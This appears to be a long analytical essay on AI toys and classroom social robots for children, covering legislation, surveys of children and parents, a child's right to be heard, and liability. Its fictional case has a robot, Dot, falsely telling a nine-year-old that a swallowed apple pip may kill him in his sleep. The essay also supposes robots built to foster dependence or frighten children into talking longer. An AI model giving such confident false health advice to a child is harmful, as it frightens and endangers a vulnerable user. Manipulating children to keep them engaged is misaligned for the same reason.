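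Under New York's narrower definition, toys that generate live replies but have no memory may remain legal. Researchers could study whether children hear unsuitable things from them without also exposing the children to a simulated friendship. If the replies proved safe, the remaining case for a ban would rest on the simulated friendship.

Other legislatures are still deciding. On 7 October 2026, Pennsylvania's House Communications and Technology Committee advanced Ciresi's bill (Pennsylvania House Democrats, 2026). In Congress, Representative Blake Moore of Utah has proposed the *AI Children’s Toy Safety Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would prohibit companies from making or supplying certain children's products that contain an AI chatbot, starting 180 days after it became law.

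If a safety standard replaces any of these bans, as the Toy Association would like, it will have to work differently from the standards for ordinary toys. A laboratory can measure how much force a bear's glass eye withstands and expect the same result from every bear from that production line. It can't test a conversation this way, because the replies and the model behind them can change. A standard could require the company to keep the tested model and instructions unchanged and to repeat the tests before any update. The company would then take longer to fix a fault that a child had found, unless the standard also let it switch the conversation off at once.

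## What children, parents and educators would let a robot decide

The bans determine which toys companies may sell, but not how much a robot may decide once it is talking with a child. Researchers have asked children this question directly, but they have mostly asked parents and educators about their worries.

### Seventeen children and three roles for a robot

For *Who's the Boss?* (2026), Pu, Rogers and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab held a 75-minute design session with 17 children aged six to nine. The researchers wanted to know when children think a robot should take control, share it or leave it to someone else. They presented the robot as a teacher, a classmate or a mentee (someone the child guides).

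The children let the teacher robot act on its own, wanted the classmate robot to behave as a peer, and expected the mentee robot to defer to them. If children carry these expectations into real conversations, whoever chooses a robot's role also affects how much control a child will accept from it. Mina might look at a picture of the goose again because a teacher robot told her to, but object to the same order from a robot she was meant to teach. A toy company could exploit this by calling its bear a teacher, even if no parent or school helped decide what it teaches.

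The children generally resisted a robot's control, especially in areas that adults regulate and in those tied to a child's own skill or self-expression. They were more open to it where they felt less competent. When Mina talks about a storybook, her opinion of the goose is self-expression, so by this pattern she would resent a robot that told her what to think of it. But she might be glad to let the robot decide when to explain a hard word, because she may feel less competent there.

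The children resisted a robot's control in areas that adults regulate, but they were more open to it where it could replace an adult's control. They also saw robots as less legitimate authorities than people. The resistance and the openness seem to conflict, but both make sense if a child doesn't want a robot enforcing bedtime in addition to her parents, yet would gladly have it do so instead of them because she feels free to argue with it. She may accept the robot, then, because she doesn't take its authority very seriously. If so, a designer who mistook her acceptance for trust and made the robot stricter would probably lose her cooperation.

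A study this small can show that some children draw such distinctions and suggest which ones to look for elsewhere, but it can't show how common they are. Even if the 17 children were a random sample and 12 of them had agreed on something, the share among all such children could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 87%. Children also change a lot between six and nine, and the study has only a few of each age. And what a child says about bossy robots in a design session may not predict what she does when a robot gives her an order.

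### What worried parents and educators in 2024

A much larger study, *Parent and Educator Concerns on the Pedagogical Use of AI-Equipped Social Robots* (Perella-Holfeld, Sallam and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 197 parents and 199 educators of 36 nationalities online. Participants read a short introduction to social robots, saw pictures of three models, and answered 42 questions about an imaginary child called Alex. For each participant, Alex was randomly either a girl or a boy, and either seven or sixteen years old. Parents pictured Alex using the robot at home, and educators pictured it in a classroom.

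| What the participants rated | Average score, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Alex should learn what the robot can and can't do | 6.39 |
| Concern about data privacy | 5.73 |
| Usefulness of social robots for children's learning | 4.64 |
| Belief in a maker's promise that conversations stay on the robot | 3.46 |

Privacy was also the most common concern when participants could write about any worry. They raised it 100 times, followed by children's social and emotional development (74 times) and uncertainty about the technology or distrust of it and its developers (43 times). So these adults thought robots could be useful but didn't trust the companies with what children tell the robots.

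The educators were more worried overall. About 70% of them added a written concern, compared with 31% of the parents. They were also slightly less confident that Alex would treat the robot respectfully, averaging 5.12 compared with the parents' 5.50. But these differences are hard to interpret, because the parents may have been picturing one child at home and the educators a class of thirty. The two groups might have agreed if both had pictured a classroom.

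In one question, both groups rated how comfortable they would be with a robot in various rooms of a home. The educators were more concerned about every room, and bathrooms and bedrooms worried both groups most. Since both groups were rating the same setting, this suggests that setting doesn't explain the whole difference between them, at least for privacy.

Alex's age made surprisingly little difference. Adults who imagined a sixteen-year-old rated privacy and usefulness about the same as those who imagined a seven-year-old. Alex's sex had some small effects. Parents worried more about the effect on a seven-year-old boy's thinking than on a girl's, while educators worried more about a seven-year-old girl's social and emotional development than about a boy's. Since the descriptions of Alex differed only in age and sex, these effects reflect what the adults assumed about boys and girls.

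The survey measured attitudes and didn't ask which decisions participants would leave to a robot. It came out before AI toys such as Kumma were in the news. Adult control came up only in the written comments and wasn't one of the survey's six topics. Nine parents and five educators wanted tools for monitoring the conversations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same number of parents and educators wanted an adult present.

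### Newer surveys

More recent surveys deal with products that families can buy. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* describes a poll of 1,004 American parents of children aged eight or under, which SSRS ran for Common Sense Media in December 2025. More than eight in ten were concerned about AI toys collecting their children's personal information, so the main worry of 2024 hasn't gone away. Most didn't want the toys to act as friends, but nearly one in five did. Those parents want something close to what New York has now banned. Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 15% had already bought such a toy.

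*How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a February survey of 1,511 American parents with children in public schools. Of these, 79% thought that a minor should need a parent's permission to use an AI chatbot, but 57% said that nobody had asked for their views on AI use in schools. Under the legitimacy argument, parents are among the people entitled to choose a child's goals, but many schools seem to be deciding without them. Most of the parents wanted to help decide their school's AI policy, with 40% saying they knew enough to do so and another 39% saying they needed more information first.

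The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, commissioned that survey and concludes from its polling that parents prefer limits to bans. Its *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) reports that 78% want schools to limit screens in the earliest grades and 11% want to ban them. But a parent who accepts twenty minutes of reading practice on a tablet may still want talking bears off the market, so these figures are weak evidence about support for the toy bans.

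Teachers may be willing to hand over more than these surveys suggest. In *Insights from Interviews with Teachers and Students* (2025), about a robot in sixth-grade computer science, participants would trust the robot to motivate pupils and to handle almost all of the learning content. They wanted to share with it the job of supporting individual pupils. Handing over content needn't mean handing over the goal, since the teacher can still put loops on the syllabus and leave the robot to explain them.

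One participant said he would ask his pupils whether they wanted the robot, the teacher or both to do a task. Few of the adults in these studies suggested anything similar.

### The child's right to be heard

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives every child who can form her own views the right to express them in "all matters affecting the child". Adults must give those views due weight according to her age and maturity. The article doesn't set a minimum age.

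Article 12 gives Mina a right to be heard, which is less than a right to decide. A teacher who listens to her reasons for wanting to talk about dinosaurs and then chooses the goose book anyway may have fully respected it. The duty falls on states, so it applies much more directly to a public school than to a toy company. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so in New York or California the argument for a child's say is mainly moral.

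How much weight a child's view deserves also depends on what she is deciding, and some decisions need hardly any maturity.

Mina knows better than any adult whether she wants to tell a robot about her father. Very little of the lesson is lost if she refuses a harmless question, but if the robot presses her until she answers, she may reveal something private that she can't take back. A robot should accept her refusal as readily when she is six as when she is sixteen.

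A child should be able to stop talking to the robot whenever she likes, but this doesn't excuse her from the lesson. Her teacher can ask her to finish the book with a classmate or on paper. The child at the robotics camp who typed "leave me alone" should at least have been able to end the conversation.

Adults can reasonably limit the range of topics, because some are unsuitable and others would take the conversation away from its purpose. Within that range, the child should normally choose. When a child asks for a story about herself, as Sarah did with ELLA, the adults should have a reason for saying no.

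**Choosing the educational goal.** A six-year-old can't judge what reading well will be worth to her at twelve, because she has never been able to do it. Adults should choose the goal, but she has a right to be heard because the choice affects her. If she says the vocabulary questions are boring, that is useful to her teacher, who may change the questions and keep the goal. The opinion of a sixteen-year-old who wants to practise for a job interview deserves far more weight, and she should often have the final say.

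A child can also have a say before any conversation starts. Ibrahim and Reynolds-Cuéllar (2026) cite earlier projects in which teenagers, in and out of school, helped design scenarios and scripts. Younger children can show what matters to them through pictures, which is easier for them than explaining it in words.

### Whether children only want amusement

An obvious objection to giving children more say is that they will choose whatever is most fun. WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* describes a two-year-old in Atlanta who held a talking rabbit and kept asking for someone to turn it back on. His mother had decided within seconds that her children wouldn't play with an AI robot. Few people would say she should have given his wish the same weight as her own judgment.

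The objection applies less well to older children. In *My Unconditional Homework Buddy* (2023), children aged ten to twelve helped design a homework robot, and they preferred one that would support their mood and their motivation to do the work. *Social Robot Scenarios for Real-World Child and Family Care Settings* (2022) describes workshops with 50 schoolchildren aged eight to twelve, whose most popular ideas were a robot to help on vaccination day, one to assist at school or with homework, and one for eye tests. When asked afterwards what they had liked about the workshop, the children named the theatre activity, so they seem to have distinguished what was fun from what a robot would be good for. Children in a homework project or school workshop may give the answers they think adults want, so these studies don't prove that they would choose the homework robot over a dancing one at home.

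A child who chooses for herself may choose well or badly. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) presented teachers and students with nearly identical scenarios about who controls AI in the classroom. In one, students choose whom to work with. The researchers drew two endings for it, one in which the group learns effectively and one in which they chat and make no progress. A teacher can let pupils choose and step in if they seem likely to chat instead of learning, which is a better policy than forbidding the choice.

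The objection is strongest when a company has designed the robot to keep the child talking. Adults then have good reason to discount her wish to continue, because the design partly produced it. They have less reason to discount her wish to stop, which she formed despite the design. This suggests that a conversation should continue only while both the child and the responsible adult agree to it. Under this rule, the four-year-old who wants another song when the group has to put its coats on would have to stop, but the educator couldn't make him continue if he wanted to leave. Research with children already works this way. The homework study began only after the parents had consented in writing and the children had agreed aloud.

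A rule for stopping the robot doesn't settle disputes about how it should help. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) reports a disagreement between a girl who wanted help with homework whenever she asked and a parent who said, "Please, no." The robot told the parent that it couldn't turn off its ability to answer questions, and suggested having the girl try each problem herself first. "Why do you have to say that?" the girl asked, adding that she could still ask Google. She had a legitimate reason to ask for help, though she may have been hoping for a shortcut. The parent's worry was also fair, but there was apparently no setting to address it. A robot that gave a hint first and an answer only after a real attempt might have satisfied both.

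### When adult control keeps a child quiet

Adults who control a conversation can also prevent a child from being heard. In the survey that Vilcarino reports, 85% of parents wanted chatbots to alert a minor's parents if the child discusses anything harmful or illegal. That would usually be sensible, but if Mina tells the robot that she is frightened of her father, the alert might go to him. She may learn from what happens next that it is safer to say nothing, which would make her less likely to get help.

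One participant in the 2024 survey had a milder version of this worry, writing that monitoring at home "does not seem like a healthy relationship between parents and children". The same person thought that a child who isn't comfortable sharing something with real people already has a deeper problem. If that is right, reading the child's transcripts may reveal the problem without making the child more willing to talk to people.

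Parents could still check for dangerous advice by reading only the robot's half of the conversation, although they would see some of what the child said if the robot repeated it. An alert about danger at home could go to a teacher or school counsellor instead of straight to the parents. Before Mina says anything about her father, someone should tell her, in words a six-year-old understands, which adults may read what she says.

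## Who answers for what the robot said

Suppose the adults have agreed on what a classroom robot is for and who may read its transcripts, and the robot still tells a child something harmful. Owen, who is nine, is talking with a robot called Dot about how plants spread their seeds, and he mentions that he swallowed an apple pip at lunch. Dot replies, "Apple pips have cyanide in them, and cyanide is a poison. You mustn't fall asleep tonight, because you might not wake up."

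Chewed apple pips release a little cyanide, but a single pip is harmless, and staying awake wouldn't protect anyone from poison. Owen doesn't know this, and he spends two nights trying to stay awake before he tells his father why.

The incident and the following details are fictional. Dot's maker buys access to an LLM from a model supplier, and Dot generates its replies live. Owen's teacher, Ms Shah, wrote the instructions for the seed activity and tried them out in September. In October the maker moved Dot to a newer model without telling schools, after a reviewer at the company had read 200 test conversations and signed a release form. When Dot gave its advice, Ms Shah was across the room with the other 27 pupils. Dot's safety filter let the reply through because it contained nothing sexual, violent or abusive.

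### What each party could foresee, prevent and stop

| Party | Could foresee | Could have prevented | Could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | That its model sometimes gives false medical advice | Some false advice, through training and stricter terms for children's products | Dot's access to the model, after a complaint |
| Robot maker | That pupils would mention things they had swallowed | The reply, by sending every health remark to an adult | The reply before Dot spoke it, and later every Dot in use |
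| Reviewer | That 200 ordinary conversations might include no health remark | The release, if she had the power to refuse it | Nothing on the day |
| School | That one adult can't teach 27 pupils and listen to a robot | Use of the robot without a second adult | Use of the robot in its classrooms |
| Teacher | That talk about seeds might lead to talk about eating them | Perhaps the reply, with a rule about health questions | Dot, if she was listening |

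The teacher's entry says "perhaps" because an LLM may not follow her rule.

Nobody could have predicted Dot's exact words, but a reply of that kind is more predictable for a party responsible for more conversations. Suppose one conversation in 500 includes a remark about health, and Dot answers a tenth of those remarks with a frightening falsehood, or one bad reply in every 5,000 conversations. If each of Ms Shah's 28 pupils talks with Dot once a week for 38 weeks, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of them hears such a reply during the year. If the maker has robots in 2,000 classes like hers, it should expect about eleven such replies a week.

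At that rate, the reviewer's 200 ordinary test conversations had a 96% chance of missing the fault. Twenty tests in which a child mentioned a health worry would have had an 88% chance of finding it. Her signature meant very little if the maker chose the tests and gave her no power to delay the release.

Her position would be different if Dot spoke only prepared lines. She would then have read and approved the sentence about cyanide, and the mistake would have been hers, although the maker would still have to explain how many lines it gave her to read in a day.

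### A gap where nobody is to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. Normally the operator answers for a machine that works as its maker specified, and the maker answers for one that doesn't. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns his house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this is fair because the operator can learn from a manual what the machine will do, and so has control over it.

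Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Their makers can't predict what they will do after adapting to new surroundings, and nobody can read what a neural network has learned by looking inside it. People can only test it and watch. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody should answer for this. He calls such cases a responsibility gap and doesn't expect society to close it by giving up the machines.

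His argument applies well to Ms Shah. No manual could list every sentence Dot might say, so Ms Shah never had the kind of control that makes a candle's owner responsible for a fire.

Matthias's argument works less well for the maker. An LLM in a product like Dot doesn't usually go on learning from each child. The supplier fixes the network before release, and only the text of the conversation changes, so the maker could have tested the same model before installing it. Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer, because a good average doesn't guarantee that a particular machine won't err. But the maker can take precautions against bad replies without knowing which child will hear one. We expect a dog owner to keep her dog on a lead even though she can't predict whom it will bite. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might have to answer for selling a machine without proper warning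 of its dangers.

He also considers having an expert check everything the machine produces. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and he points out that if every such machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The same objection applies to having an adult approve everything one robot says to one child.

### What control would have required

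In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons and developed it into two conditions that could also apply to other machines. Their starting point is that a person's presence isn't enough for control. She may have a button to press but lack the information to press it at the right moment.

Under their tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Part of this requirement is that if the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently, and in the right way. They illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

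Dot may have made a similar mistake. Suppose it responds with alarm whenever a child has swallowed something. If Owen had swallowed a button battery, which can cause severe burns inside the body within hours, alarm would have been right, and an observer might have praised the robot for its caution. We can tell whether Dot tracks danger only by comparing its answers about the battery and the pip, which should differ. Dot also has to track Ms Shah's reasons. She would want any child with a health worry to tell an adult at once, but Dot didn't send Owen to anyone.

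Designers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, Dot could answer any remark about illness, injury or swallowing with a fixed reply, such as "Let's tell Ms Shah about that now", and send her an alert. This would avoid relying on the LLM to judge how poisonous a pip is.

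The tracking condition requires human reasons but does not specify whose. A system can therefore meet it while serving a bad purpose. For example, a robot that carried out a company's plan to make children dependent on it might be under meaningful human control. The argument from legitimacy is still needed to determine which humans should have that control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that someone involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. They say this can fail with weapons when the programmers know the machine's limits but leave the responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the machine.

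Owen's school may have the same problem. The maker's engineers know the new model exaggerates medical dangers but assume a teacher is listening. Ms Shah knows she is responsible for her class but assumes the company has tested Dot with nine-year-olds. Each side relies on the other, so nobody has both kinds of understanding.

Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision, as a drunk driver's comes from the decision to drink. Users should therefore check a system before they depend on it, and designers should make that check possible. Ms Shah tested the robot in September, but the maker later replaced the model without telling her, so her test was no longer evidence of how the robot in her classroom would behave. If the maker had announced the change and she had ignored it, she would be partly responsible.

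A company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by appointing one well-informed employee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people who are also able and motivated to prevent harm, but a school can't easily find out whether a company employs any.

### Why the teacher would probably get the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame can fall on the person nearest to a machine, even if she had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

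Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver could be charged. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

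Ms Shah is in a similar position. Owen's father can find her at the school gate the next morning, and he has probably never heard of the model supplier. Dot also has no obvious fault, since it didn't break down, its filter ran normally and its off switch worked, so people notice that a teacher wasn't listening. But Dot's advice takes about nine seconds to say. To prevent it, Ms Shah would have had to hear the word "cyanide" from across the room, guess what was coming and reach the switch.

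Aviation has a comparable arrangement. Elish explains that American certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly. A robot maker who tells schools that the teacher is always in control because she has an off switch also assumes that a person can take over in time.

The operator doesn't always get the blame when a machine causes harm. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer got the blame. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had already spent months studying its causes by the time the accidents became widely known. The case is a good reason for Owen's school to find out what happened before it tells parents who was at fault.

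Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, though she warns that people who wrongly think they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Her concept doesn't excuse every operator. If two other pupils had told Ms Shah that Dot was frightening them and she had kept using it, she would deserve blame.

On these facts, the maker should answer for most of the incident. It had the best information about the risk, chose the tests, changed the model and could have added the fixed reply. The school should answer for asking one teacher to look after a class and a robot at once. Ms Shah should give Owen's family an honest account of what she saw and did, but she doesn't have to accept blame for the reply.

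### The rules in the European Union

The law doesn't follow this division closely. If Owen's school is in the European Union, the first question is whether Dot counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, because the Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Point 3 of Annex III, which Media & Learning (2026) reproduces, lists four uses in education:

- deciding admission or assigning people to institutions
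- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or be able to enter
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Talking with a child isn't on the list. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, treats a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades, but not a tool that gives feedback on reading or pronunciation only to learners. Dot gives no marks, so it probably isn't high-risk. It would become high-risk if its maker added a weekly score for each pupil and Ms Shah used the scores for end-of-year grades, even though its advice about the pip would be no more dangerous. The Commission is mainly concerned here that AI may determine the course of someone's education and career, but a conversation can harm a child without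 affecting either.

The boundary is less clear for a robot that judges a child's answer and then chooses what to ask, as ELLA does. The Act's wording about steering a person's learning could cover such a robot even if nobody gives a grade. But the Commission excludes a companion for neurodivergent pupils that adjusts materials and pace, partly because its makers don't intend it for grading or assessment. The examples are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the Act differently.

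AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a toy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, limits "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes systems that only assist the user. Dot's conversation system would therefore not qualify. The filter that screens the conversation conceivably could, if Dot were a toy that needed an outside safety assessment.

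Under Article 14 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would have helped Ms Shah, because her school could not simply have handed her the robot.

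But the high-risk rules don't apply yet, even to a robot that grades. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI inside products such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared. It also relaxed a duty that applies to more than high-risk systems. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The strict duty was a burden on small organisations, but the tracing condition depends on staff having this knowledge.

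Article 5 of the Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if the aim or effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because an effect is enough, Owen's parents wouldn't have to show that anyone meant to frighten him. They would still have to show that Dot exploited his age, which is hard to argue from a single mistaken answer. The ban would fit much better if a company had found that frightened children talk for longer and had built its robot to frighten them.

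Compensation comes under a different law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. A family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable, as can a maker whose update caused the defect.

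Owen's family would face two difficulties. The first is that the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so two sleepless nights probably wouldn't qualify, but an anxiety disorder could. The second is whether false advice is a defect at all. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. That case fell under the older directive, but information isn't a product under the new one either.

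Dot's maker could argue that it supplied a working robot which gave wrong information. The family would answer that a columnist wrote the horseradish tip, whereas Dot's software produced the sentence about cyanide as part of its operation. The family seems to have the better argument, since Dot is made to produce replies for children. But if Dot was on the market before 9 December, the older directive would normally govern the claim.

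### The rules in England

England has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the new directive doesn't apply there. The main document written for schools is the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards last updated in January 2026. It is guidance, so Owen's parents couldn't sue over a breach alone, but they could use it to argue what a careful company would have done.

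Most of the expectations fall on suppliers, who should test new versions before release, record prompts and responses, set up a formal complaints procedure, and make sure that products don't express unjustified confidence. Dot's reply sounded entirely certain. Some standards depend on companies further up the supply chain, but the Department makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for ensuring they are met. Dot's maker therefore couldn't answer a complaint by blaming the model supplier.

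Any social robot would have trouble meeting another part of the standards. The Department expects products to avoid names, characters and "I think", except in short role-play with a clear teaching purpose. Dot has a name and presumably a face. Leo told a boy that it had thought of him, so what it says would have to change considerably. The Department wants to discourage emotional dependence, but applying this standard strictly would remove most of the features that make these robots social.

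When a school sets up a product, it should enter the contact details of its safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils from harm. The supplier should confirm those details before the product starts. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), the education minister Olivia Bailey said that schools should carefully assess the benefits and risks of any use of AI by pupils.

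The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) tells staff to follow the product safety standards at all times and to use AI in line with the national guidance on keeping children safe. This may be sensible for a teacher choosing between two products, but Ms Shah can't know whether Dot's maker tested its October update. A headteacher could later point out that staff had to follow the standards, which would make Ms Shah what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The supplier should have to show the school its test results, so that the teacher doesn't have to vouch for them.

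If Owen suffered a recognised psychiatric illness, his parents could claim in negligence, normally against the body that runs the school and possibly against the maker. English courts don't usually award damages for fright alone.

### What the Character.AI cases left undecided

American courts have not settled who is liable for a chatbot's words to a child, though they came close in a case that Megan Garcia brought after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the US constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech.

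In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including claims against Google. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She also accepted that the app could be a product under liability law where the claims concerned its design, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury heard the case. They didn't publish the terms. The settlements set no legal precedent, and an early decision by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. It remains open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, whether harmful words can themselves be a product defect, and how a court would divide liability between the company that runs a chatbot and the one that supplies the technology.

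An American lawyer acting for Owen would probably focus on design, arguing that Dot had no fixed reply for health remarks and that the maker hadn't tested the new model with any. The company would reply that the complaint was really about two sentences, which is close to the argument about horseradish. A well-documented design fault would help the family in both places. The earlier cases are otherwise a poor guide, because they involved long relationships with chatbots and, in some, a child's death.

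### Records and the child's privacy

Someone has to establish what Dot said and why, whatever the legal route. A company can easily dismiss a nine-year-old's report that "the robot said I was going to die."

| Record | What it would show | Information about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and instructions | That the maker changed the model after Ms Shah's test | None |
| Who approved each change, and on what tests | That nobody tested a remark about health | None |
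| Dot's replies | What Dot said, and whether other children heard it too | Some, where Dot repeats what a child said |
| Transcript of Owen's words | What Dot was replying to | A great deal |
| Sound recording | Whether the software heard him correctly | The most, including his voice |

The recording can matter because the transcript may be wrong. "I ate a pip" sounds similar to "eighty pips", and chewing eighty pips would be a good reason to call a doctor. If speech recognition made that mistake, Owen would seem to have exaggerated, and the maker might blame him. Only the recording would show that he hadn't and that the speech recognition was partly at fault. Dot's advice would still have been wrong, since a child who has swallowed something dangerous needs an adult, and staying awake won't help him.

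Recording the approver's name is useful only if she had time to review properly and the authority to say no. Otherwise, the company has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. Even an approver with enough time and authority may approve by habit.

The school also needs several ways to stop the robot. Ms Shah's switch ends one conversation. The school can withdraw Dot from every class, and the maker can block replies about poisons on all its robots within hours. The maker should also be able to return to the September model, which it can do only if it has kept a record of versions. The Department for Education expects time limits that a pupil can't bypass, but these wouldn't have helped Owen because his conversation went wrong in nine seconds.

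If each of the 28 pupils talks with Dot for ten minutes a week, recordings of every conversation would total about 177 hours after one school year. Nearly all of it would be irrelevant to any complaint, and some of it would be about families, friends and fears. The Department for Education expects products to log conversations and alert staff to worrying disclosures, but also to store the minimum data, restrict access to authorised staff and use the data for nothing else. It also expects teachers to get reports on how much personal information a pupil shares, without its content. Such a report protects privacy fairly well, but it would not have revealed Owen's problem, because the worrying part was Dot's reply and Owen had disclosed only that he ate an apple.

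Different records can be kept for different lengths of time. The versions and approvals contain nothing about any child, so the maker could keep them for at least ten years, the usual outer limit for claims under the new directive. Dot's replies could be kept for a school year under a code instead of a name. Recordings could be deleted after a week and the children's words after a month, unless someone complains. The school would then have the maker preserve that child's conversation. Owen spoke up on the third day, so his family would have all the records of his conversation. A girl who said nothing until the summer would have lost her own half of the conversation but could still prove what Dot had told her.

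Companies may want to keep more, since a court can hold missing evidence against them. A school could write deletion dates into its contract, so that the maker can show it deleted a recording on schedule and not to hide evidence. The contract should also bar the maker from training models on what it keeps.

Owen's father could reasonably refuse to let anyone keep his son's words, even for a month. He has much less reason to object to a file of only Dot's replies. On the day he complains, the maker could search that file for "cyanide" and tell the other schools which of their classes had heard the same advice.
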